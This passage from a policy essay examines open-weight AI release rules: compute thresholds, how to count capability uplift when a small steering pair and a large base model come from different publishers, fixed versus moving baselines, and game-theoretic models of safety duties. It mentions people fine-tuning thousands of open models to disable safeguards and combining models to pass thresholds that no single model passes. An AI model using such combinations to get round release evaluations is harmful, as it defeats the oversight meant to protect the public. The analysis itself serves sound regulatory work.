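Even if a regulator counts both, the small model's total leaves out almost all the compute used to train R1, the teacher it learned from. R1's pretraining alone took around 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, some 10,000 times that total.

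Compute thresholds are useful because a company can estimate its training compute before training starts, and nobody has to agree on which tests measure danger. They are a decent first filter for deciding which developers should run careful evaluations, but a poor measure of what a release adds, particularly when someone else has already pretrained the base model.

### Proposals to assess many variants

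In 2026 work on risk management, Tse and colleagues propose that before release, a developer should consider the "distribution" of variants that other people might make, instead of one finished system. They recommend simulating attacks on the weights, giving auditors full access to the model, and comparing the results with existing tools and proprietary models.

The framework gives no method for estimating how likely each variant is, although the word "distribution" suggests weighting variants by likelihood. It measures dangerous capability by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract, so in practice the result depends on the worst variant tested. That is probably right for irreversible releases. It also makes the choice of variants critical, since a dangerous combination that nobody thinks to test can't affect the result.

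Zhang approaches the problem from the attacker's side. He argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, which makes their tests hard to interpret or compare. He proposes that they specify six attributes before testing:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the subject
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- time horizon

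He compares this to the plans medical researchers register before a trial, which make it harder to change the question after seeing the results.

Specifying the attacker's resources and time horizon could help a developer decide which combinations to test, since steering mostly suits attackers who can run a large model but not train it. The time horizon matters most for open weights, because a patient attacker can wait for someone to publish a better specialist. The developer still won't know how good that specialist will be, but specifying a patient attacker makes it clear that a test against today's derivatives doesn't cover all future ones.

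Tse and colleagues want developers to monitor derivatives on public sites after release, and they describe fingerprints that could help trace a derivative to its base model. These measures would not detect steering itself, but a developer that monitors these sites could find new small specialist models and test them with its large model.

Tse and colleagues also suggest that hosting sites could check who is downloading a risky model. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has similarly called on model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules and list prohibited uses. But the small pair and the large model can sit on different sites, and each may look harmless. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose, and dividing the system among three publishers is unlikely to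 make that easier.

Developers could also separate selected capabilities into modules during pretraining, then publish the model without the dangerous modules. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have shown this only at small scale. It would be a stronger measure than withholding a tuned version, because the published base model would lack the capability itself. A small specialist model from elsewhere might restore some of it, so it would be worth testing the published model with outside models.

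### The dispute over open weights in 2026

In 2024 the NTIA decided not to recommend restricting open weights. It proposed that the US government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. The debate over restrictions has since intensified, partly because open-weight models have improved so much. Zhang cites an estimate that they lag behind the best closed models by six months to a year.

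Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for fewer restrictions in August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes his view that American open-source models should be the best in the world, and that this requires removing the hurdles they face in competing. He presented the issue as a contest with Chinese developers. Fewer restrictions are also in Meta's commercial interest, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed.

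Supporters of open weights have reasons besides national competition. Tse and colleagues list several:

- Outside researchers can check a developer's claims.
- Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own machines.
- People can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect.
- Security teams can inspect a model and run it themselves, without depending on a few closed providers.

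Those who favour restrictions point out that a developer can't recall published weights. Zhang adds that attackers may benefit more than defenders from cyber capabilities, since an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them. Defenders also need to trust an AI tool before they use it in an important system. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

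Restricted access lets developers help defenders first. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its Critical-rated model, only to selected security customers. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla considered highly severe, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. A developer that publishes weights gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, unless it stages the release as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. But under restricted access, OpenAI decides which defenders get the model, and it may leave out a small hospital or a foreign government.

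Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised restricting open weights as one of the strongest safeguards available, but have no clear process for deciding when to use it. Competition puts any one developer or country that holds back at a disadvantage. If the United States restricted its own developers' weights, people could still download Alibaba's Qwen models, including both the small pair and the large model. This supports Zuckerberg's point about competition, but it isn't evidence that a new and more capable release would be safe.

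## How to count uplift when the parts have different publishers

Suppose a regulator sets a release threshold of 60 on a trivia test, which stands in here for a test of a dangerous skill. A company has a large base model that scores 45.2. An unrelated research group has trained a small model that scores 55.8, starting from a small base model that is already public. Liu and colleagues tested models with these scores. When they used the small trained model and its base to steer the large model, the large model scored 62.7. Neither publisher's own weights reach the threshold, but anyone who downloads all three models can pass it.

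### The order of release

How much each release adds depends on the order, even though people end up with the same models either way. If the company publishes first, the best public score is 45.2 until the group's model raises it to 62.7, a gain of 17.5 points. If the group publishes first, the best score is already 55.8, and the company's model adds only 6.9.

The table assumes that the best public score was 30 before either release, which is an invented figure.

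| Order | Earlier release adds | Later release adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model, then small tuned model | 15.2 | 17.5 | 32.7 |
| Small tuned model, then large base model | 25.8 | 6.9 | 32.7 |

In either order, the contributions add up to the true total. But if the company and the group each work out what their own model adds to the other's, they will report 6.9 and 17.5 points, or 24.4 together. Both figures include the 6.9 points between 55.8 and 62.7, which require both models. Neither includes the 15.2 points between 30 and 45.2, which either model could supply alone. A regulator who adds up developers' separate estimates will therefore count some uplift twice and miss some.

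Game theorists often use the Shapley value, which averages each participant's contribution over every order in which they could be added. Here it gives the large model 11.05 points and the small tuned model 21.65, for a total of 32.7. This might be a fair way to split the cost of monitoring between the publishers. It is much less useful for a release decision, because withholding whichever model comes last keeps the public below 60, regardless of that model's average share.

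Uplift can also be measured against what would have become public anyway, instead of only what is already public. But if a rival is about to publish an equally good large model, the company can then argue that holding back would delay the combination by only a month. The rival can argue the same about the company, and both publish. Counting only what is already public avoids this problem, although it overstates the uplift when a rival release is certain.

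### Derivatives pull both ways

A new derivative can raise both the best score people can reach with a large model and the best they can reach without it. The large model's measured uplift goes up only if the score with it rises by more than the score without it.

Liu and colleagues' small arithmetic model had this effect, increasing the steering gain from 9.0 to 13.3 points. But their small code model outscored the steered model on the DS-1000 programming test, so the large base model added nothing there.

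In the trivia example, publishing the large model before the small tuned model exists adds 15.2 points and leaves the public well below the threshold of 60. Publishing it afterwards adds only 6.9 points but takes the public past 60. A reviewer who looks only at marginal uplift will therefore worry less about the release that crosses the threshold.

The right measure depends on how harm relates to the score. If harm rises steadily with the score, 6.9 points is less serious than 15.2, wherever the points fall. If a novice becomes able to finish a dangerous task at a score of roughly 60, the last 6.9 points matter most. Developers rarely know which is true for a real hazard.

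### Moving and fixed baselines

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that including every earlier release in the baseline lets small increases in risk add up. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call this a "slippery slope" and say that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk.

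Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 5 points to the best public score, which starts at 40. The fifth release can take the score past 60 even if every developer complies. This growth is at most linear. If the rule instead lets each release add 10% to the existing risk, growth can be exponential, and the total can more than double after eight releases.

Raman and colleagues object most strongly to comparing a developer's new open-weight model with its previous one, because a company could then publish a family from the smallest model to the largest and measure each against the one before. They accept that comparisons with other models can be useful, but they don't want developers to rely on them alone. For weapons risks, they propose a threshold based on comparing a model with internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals.

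Both sides of this dispute appeal to the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Wallace and colleagues write that because OpenAI could do so little after releasing gpt-oss, it put more emphasis than in its earlier releases on how the model differed from existing technology. Raman and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They point out that a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, so an open-weight model that only matches it makes the capability permanent. This is a good reason to leave closed models out of the baseline for an open-weight release, or at least to count them less.

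One objection to Raman and colleagues is that a fixed baseline restricts releases that add nothing. Tse and colleagues write that an open-weight model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Once the company's and the group's models are both public, a second company might release another large base model that also reaches 62.7 when steered. A fixed threshold would stop this release without making anyone much safer. It would also protect the first company from competition merely because it published earlier.

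"Nothing" is a slight exaggeration, since the second model might be easier to run and would be a backup if the first were removed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find copies. Removal is a weaker barrier when another publisher offers an equivalent model.

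It seems best to keep both baselines, because a fixed one measures how dangerous the public's total capability has become, and a moving one measures whether withholding a particular model would change that. If the total is already too high and a model adds nothing, withholding it achieves little, and the effort should go into defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If the total is too high and the model adds a little more, the developer should withhold it, but a developer that looked only at the moving baseline would wrongly release it.

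Keeping both baselines requires somebody to track the total. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the appropriate release threshold. Because their framework also accounts for society's ability to absorb harm, stronger defences could justify releasing a model that would have been too dangerous earlier. Stronger defences are a much better reason to change the threshold than somebody else having already released an equally dangerous model.

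A fixed baseline can allow some measurable increases. Raman and colleagues worry that treating every measurable increase as unacceptable would discourage developers from building sensitive tests. They want small increases to lead to further tests and more work on safeguards, and only substantial increases to lead to restrictions.

### Five counting rules

A regulator could give publishers any of at least five rules for counting uplift. The table applies each rule to the trivia example, with the threshold at 60. The last rule binds only the research group, and the others bind only the company.

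| Rule | Large base model comes last | Small tuned model comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Own weights only | Misses the crossing | Misses the crossing |
| Everything people can assemble at release | Stops the large model | Misses the crossing |
| Own weights plus a 20-point margin | Stops the large model | Stops the large model |
| Own weights, with later reassessment | Misses the crossing | Detects the crossing afterwards |
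| Duties on the derivative's publisher | Misses the crossing | Stops the small tuned model |

#### Own weights only

A company can test its own weights before release, and others can repeat the test. The result doesn't depend on what third parties have recently posted, and the company is responsible only for what it controls. These are serious advantages for a rule that carries legal penalties.

The drawback is that every publisher can pass even when the public crosses the threshold. How often this happens depends on how hard the company tries to improve its weights before testing them. On trivia, direct fine-tuning reached 63.1, so a good worst-case test would have revealed the problem without the group's model.

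#### Everything people can assemble at release

Testing a model together with everything already public comes closest to measuring counterfactual uplift, because it shows what people will be able to do the day after release. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating interactions between models, warning that testing models one at a time can understate the risk. They cite work by Mangal and colleagues in which a coalition of open pretrained models outperformed single fine-tuned ones on various tasks.

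The rule makes planning difficult for the company. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A small model that somebody posts the week before launch could make one unreleasable, and a rival could do this deliberately. The rule also ignores later derivatives, so the company could publish a model on Monday that it would have had to withhold had it waited until Friday.

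#### A margin for future derivatives

Of the five rules, only a safety margin makes the company allow for derivatives nobody has made yet. For models intended for open release, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway to it. Tse and colleagues also want a stricter standard for open weights, but don't say how much stricter.

Choosing the size of the margin is hard because the gain from steering varies widely by task. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, steering with the task's own small pair added 6.7 points on DS-1000, 17.5 on trivia and 44.3 on arithmetic. A 20-point margin would have been about three times the DS-1000 gain and less than half the arithmetic gain. Much of the arithmetic gain came from getting the base model to write out its steps, so a company could use a smaller margin if it fine-tuned the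 model first and added the margin to the fine-tuned model's score.

A margin that is too large blocks useful models because of derivatives that may never appear. One way to reduce this risk is to make the margin depend on what testing the company has done. Raman and colleagues pass on a recommendation that thresholds should be stricter when developers have analysed fewer kinds of harm. Similarly, a company that had tested its model in combination with the best public specialists could be allowed a smaller margin than one that had tested the model by itself. This would also give companies a reason to test more.

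#### Reassessment when a strong derivative appears

Reassessment lets a company respond to derivatives that exist instead of guessing about future ones. Tse and colleagues propose retesting after changes to the developer's own model, tools or release method. Reassessment would extend this to new small models from third parties.

The drawback is that the company has already published the weights. Tse and colleagues accept that when a released model turns out to be in their red zone, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. For example, a hosting site could remove the small tuned model, which helps most if few people have downloaded it. The company could also warn defenders and consider the new score before its next release.

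The company also needs to choose carefully what triggers a retest. If it retested only when a small model beat the best public score, it would have missed DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was poor at science questions but useful for steering. A derivative may also appear years later, when the company has lost interest in the old model or no longer exists.

#### Duties on the derivative's publisher

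When the small tuned model is published last, the research group is the only party that can still prevent the combination. It also knows what went into the training data, which the company may never find out. So it is reasonable to ask the group to check the combination before it publishes, especially if it has trained the model on something hazardous.

This would be hard to enforce. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards. The publishers of those models are unlikely to volunteer them for testing. Casper and colleagues also note that open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification in different jurisdictions, which makes it even less clear who is accountable.

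Licences are of limited help. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that people who upload derivatives don't reliably keep the original model's use restrictions. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military users allegedly adopted even though the licence prohibited it.

Even a willing publisher may be unable to test the combination, because that requires running the large model, and a group that can train a model with 7 billion parameters may not have the hardware to run one with 70 billion. This duty also has no effect when the large model is released last, because the group's model was below the threshold when the group published it.

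A rule could instead require whoever publishes last to test every combination people can then assemble. This would catch the trivia combination whichever part came out first, but it would impose a heavy duty on thousands of people whose models are harmless. A workable version might exempt small publishers unless their training data concern a listed hazard, in which case they could send the model to a hosting site or public institute for the combined test.

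### How much anyone can measure

Testing every combination is impossible even with a modest number of models. With 100 small specialists, a company has 100 ways to add one to its large model, 4,950 ways to add two and 161,700 ways to add three. It could reasonably start with single specialists, since Ouyang and colleagues found that adding several similar pairs did worse than using the best one.

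*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that regulators address this burden by determining the minimum information an evaluation must provide, then looking for the least burdensome evaluation among those that are equally effective. Evaluators would document how effective and burdensome their tests are compared with the alternatives. For example, if testing the ten best specialists nearly always found the same maximum as testing all 100, requiring the longer test would be hard to justify.

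Picking the best score from many combinations also biases the result upward. If 100 combinations are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high by luck. A company could wrongly conclude that it had crossed the threshold. It can correct for this by retesting the winning combination on new questions.

Even for a single model, the result may depend on how the rule treats uncertainty. Raman and colleagues describe two options: comparing the threshold with the average estimate, or with the upper end of its confidence interval. If the trivia test has only 200 questions, the 95% interval around the small tuned model's score of 55.8 runs from about 49 to 63. The research group would then pass if the regulator uses the average and fail if it uses the upper end.

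Bringing the upper end of that interval below 60 would take about 540 questions. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample when an interval overlaps the threshold. That is sensible, but good questions about hazardous skills are expensive to write, and studies with human participants cost even more. A small publisher could therefore fail only because it couldn't afford a precise test.

### Fairness and incentives

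Any rule that applies only to the latest release gives publishers a reason to time their releases strategically, which doesn't make the final combination any safer. With a threshold on combinations, the company wants to publish before the group. If the rule limits how much a release adds, the company may prefer to wait until the small tuned model has raised the baseline, because its own release then adds 6.9 points instead of 15.2.

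Careful developers also take on burdens that careless ones avoid. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another freely publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation. If the careful company then has to include its rival's model in the baseline, the rival's carelessness becomes an argument for the careful company to publish too.

#### An economic model of upstream and downstream duties

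Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study how a general-purpose model's creator and a fine-tuner respond to safety rules. In the simplest version, the creator brings the model to safety level x and the fine-tuner raises it to y. Revenue is r times y, and the creator receives a share δ. Their profits are

creator: δry − c₀x²

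fine-tuner: (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

where c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work. A regulator can require a minimum x, a minimum y or both. The table gives results calculated from these formulas for r = 4, an equal split of revenue and both cost factors equal to 1.

| Minimum safety levels | x | y | Creator's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Fine-tuner only, 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
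| Creator 1.1, fine-tuner 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Without regulation, the creator and the fine-tuner each do one unit of safety work, for a final level of 2.0. If a rule requires only the fine-tuner to meet a minimum of 1.6, the creator knows the final product will reach that level anyway, so it stops spending on safety and still collects half the revenue. The final level then falls to 1.6. With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 for the fine-tuner alone has this effect.

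Each side pays for its own safety work but receives only half the resulting revenue, so without a rule both do too little. Suitable safety minimums for both sides can improve safety and profits, because they assure each side that the other will contribute.

This is a warning about placing all the duties on the derivative's publisher, because the large model's developer might then leave safety to others. But Laufer and colleagues find that regulation backfires in this way when the developer would have invested in safety without it. A developer that never intended to test its open-weight model has no safety work to cut. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest with developers that already take some care.

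*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no backfiring in a different model, in which one provider sells access to several competing firms. More safety data reduces the number of costly accidents, with diminishing returns. Minimum safety levels for either the provider or the firms increase investment. Without regulation, the provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of preventing accidents. Strict rules reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

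Tsoy attributes the different result partly to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs and bargaining, and to their model's lack of competition between fine-tuners. Competition is certainly realistic, but Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers failures that damage a business's own reputation, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. If a stranger uses a steered model to cause harm, the publishers may lose no customers.

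Neither model fits the trivia example closely, because both assume that the upstream and downstream parties share revenue or negotiate a price. The company and the research group have no contract, and the group may earn nothing from its model. Neither party can pay the other to be more careful, so there is less reason to expect the market to produce adequate safety without rules.

Rules can also affect how many derivatives people make. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a developer chooses how open to make its model and pays a penalty if it falls short of a legal standard of openness. In the paper's formula, halving openness doubles the fine-tuner's cost for a given improvement. A suitable penalty can lead the developer to open its model further, which increases fine-tuning. If the penalty is too small for the openness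 required, the developer stays closed and pays it, and both parties lose money without any gain in openness. A very strict standard with a high penalty can make the developer withdraw.

Qiu and colleagues treat better fine-tuned models as a benefit and leave safety risks out of their analysis, which is probably right for most derivatives. But a government that rewards openness while restricting dangerous combinations would encourage people to publish more of the small models that a large model's developer then has to test.
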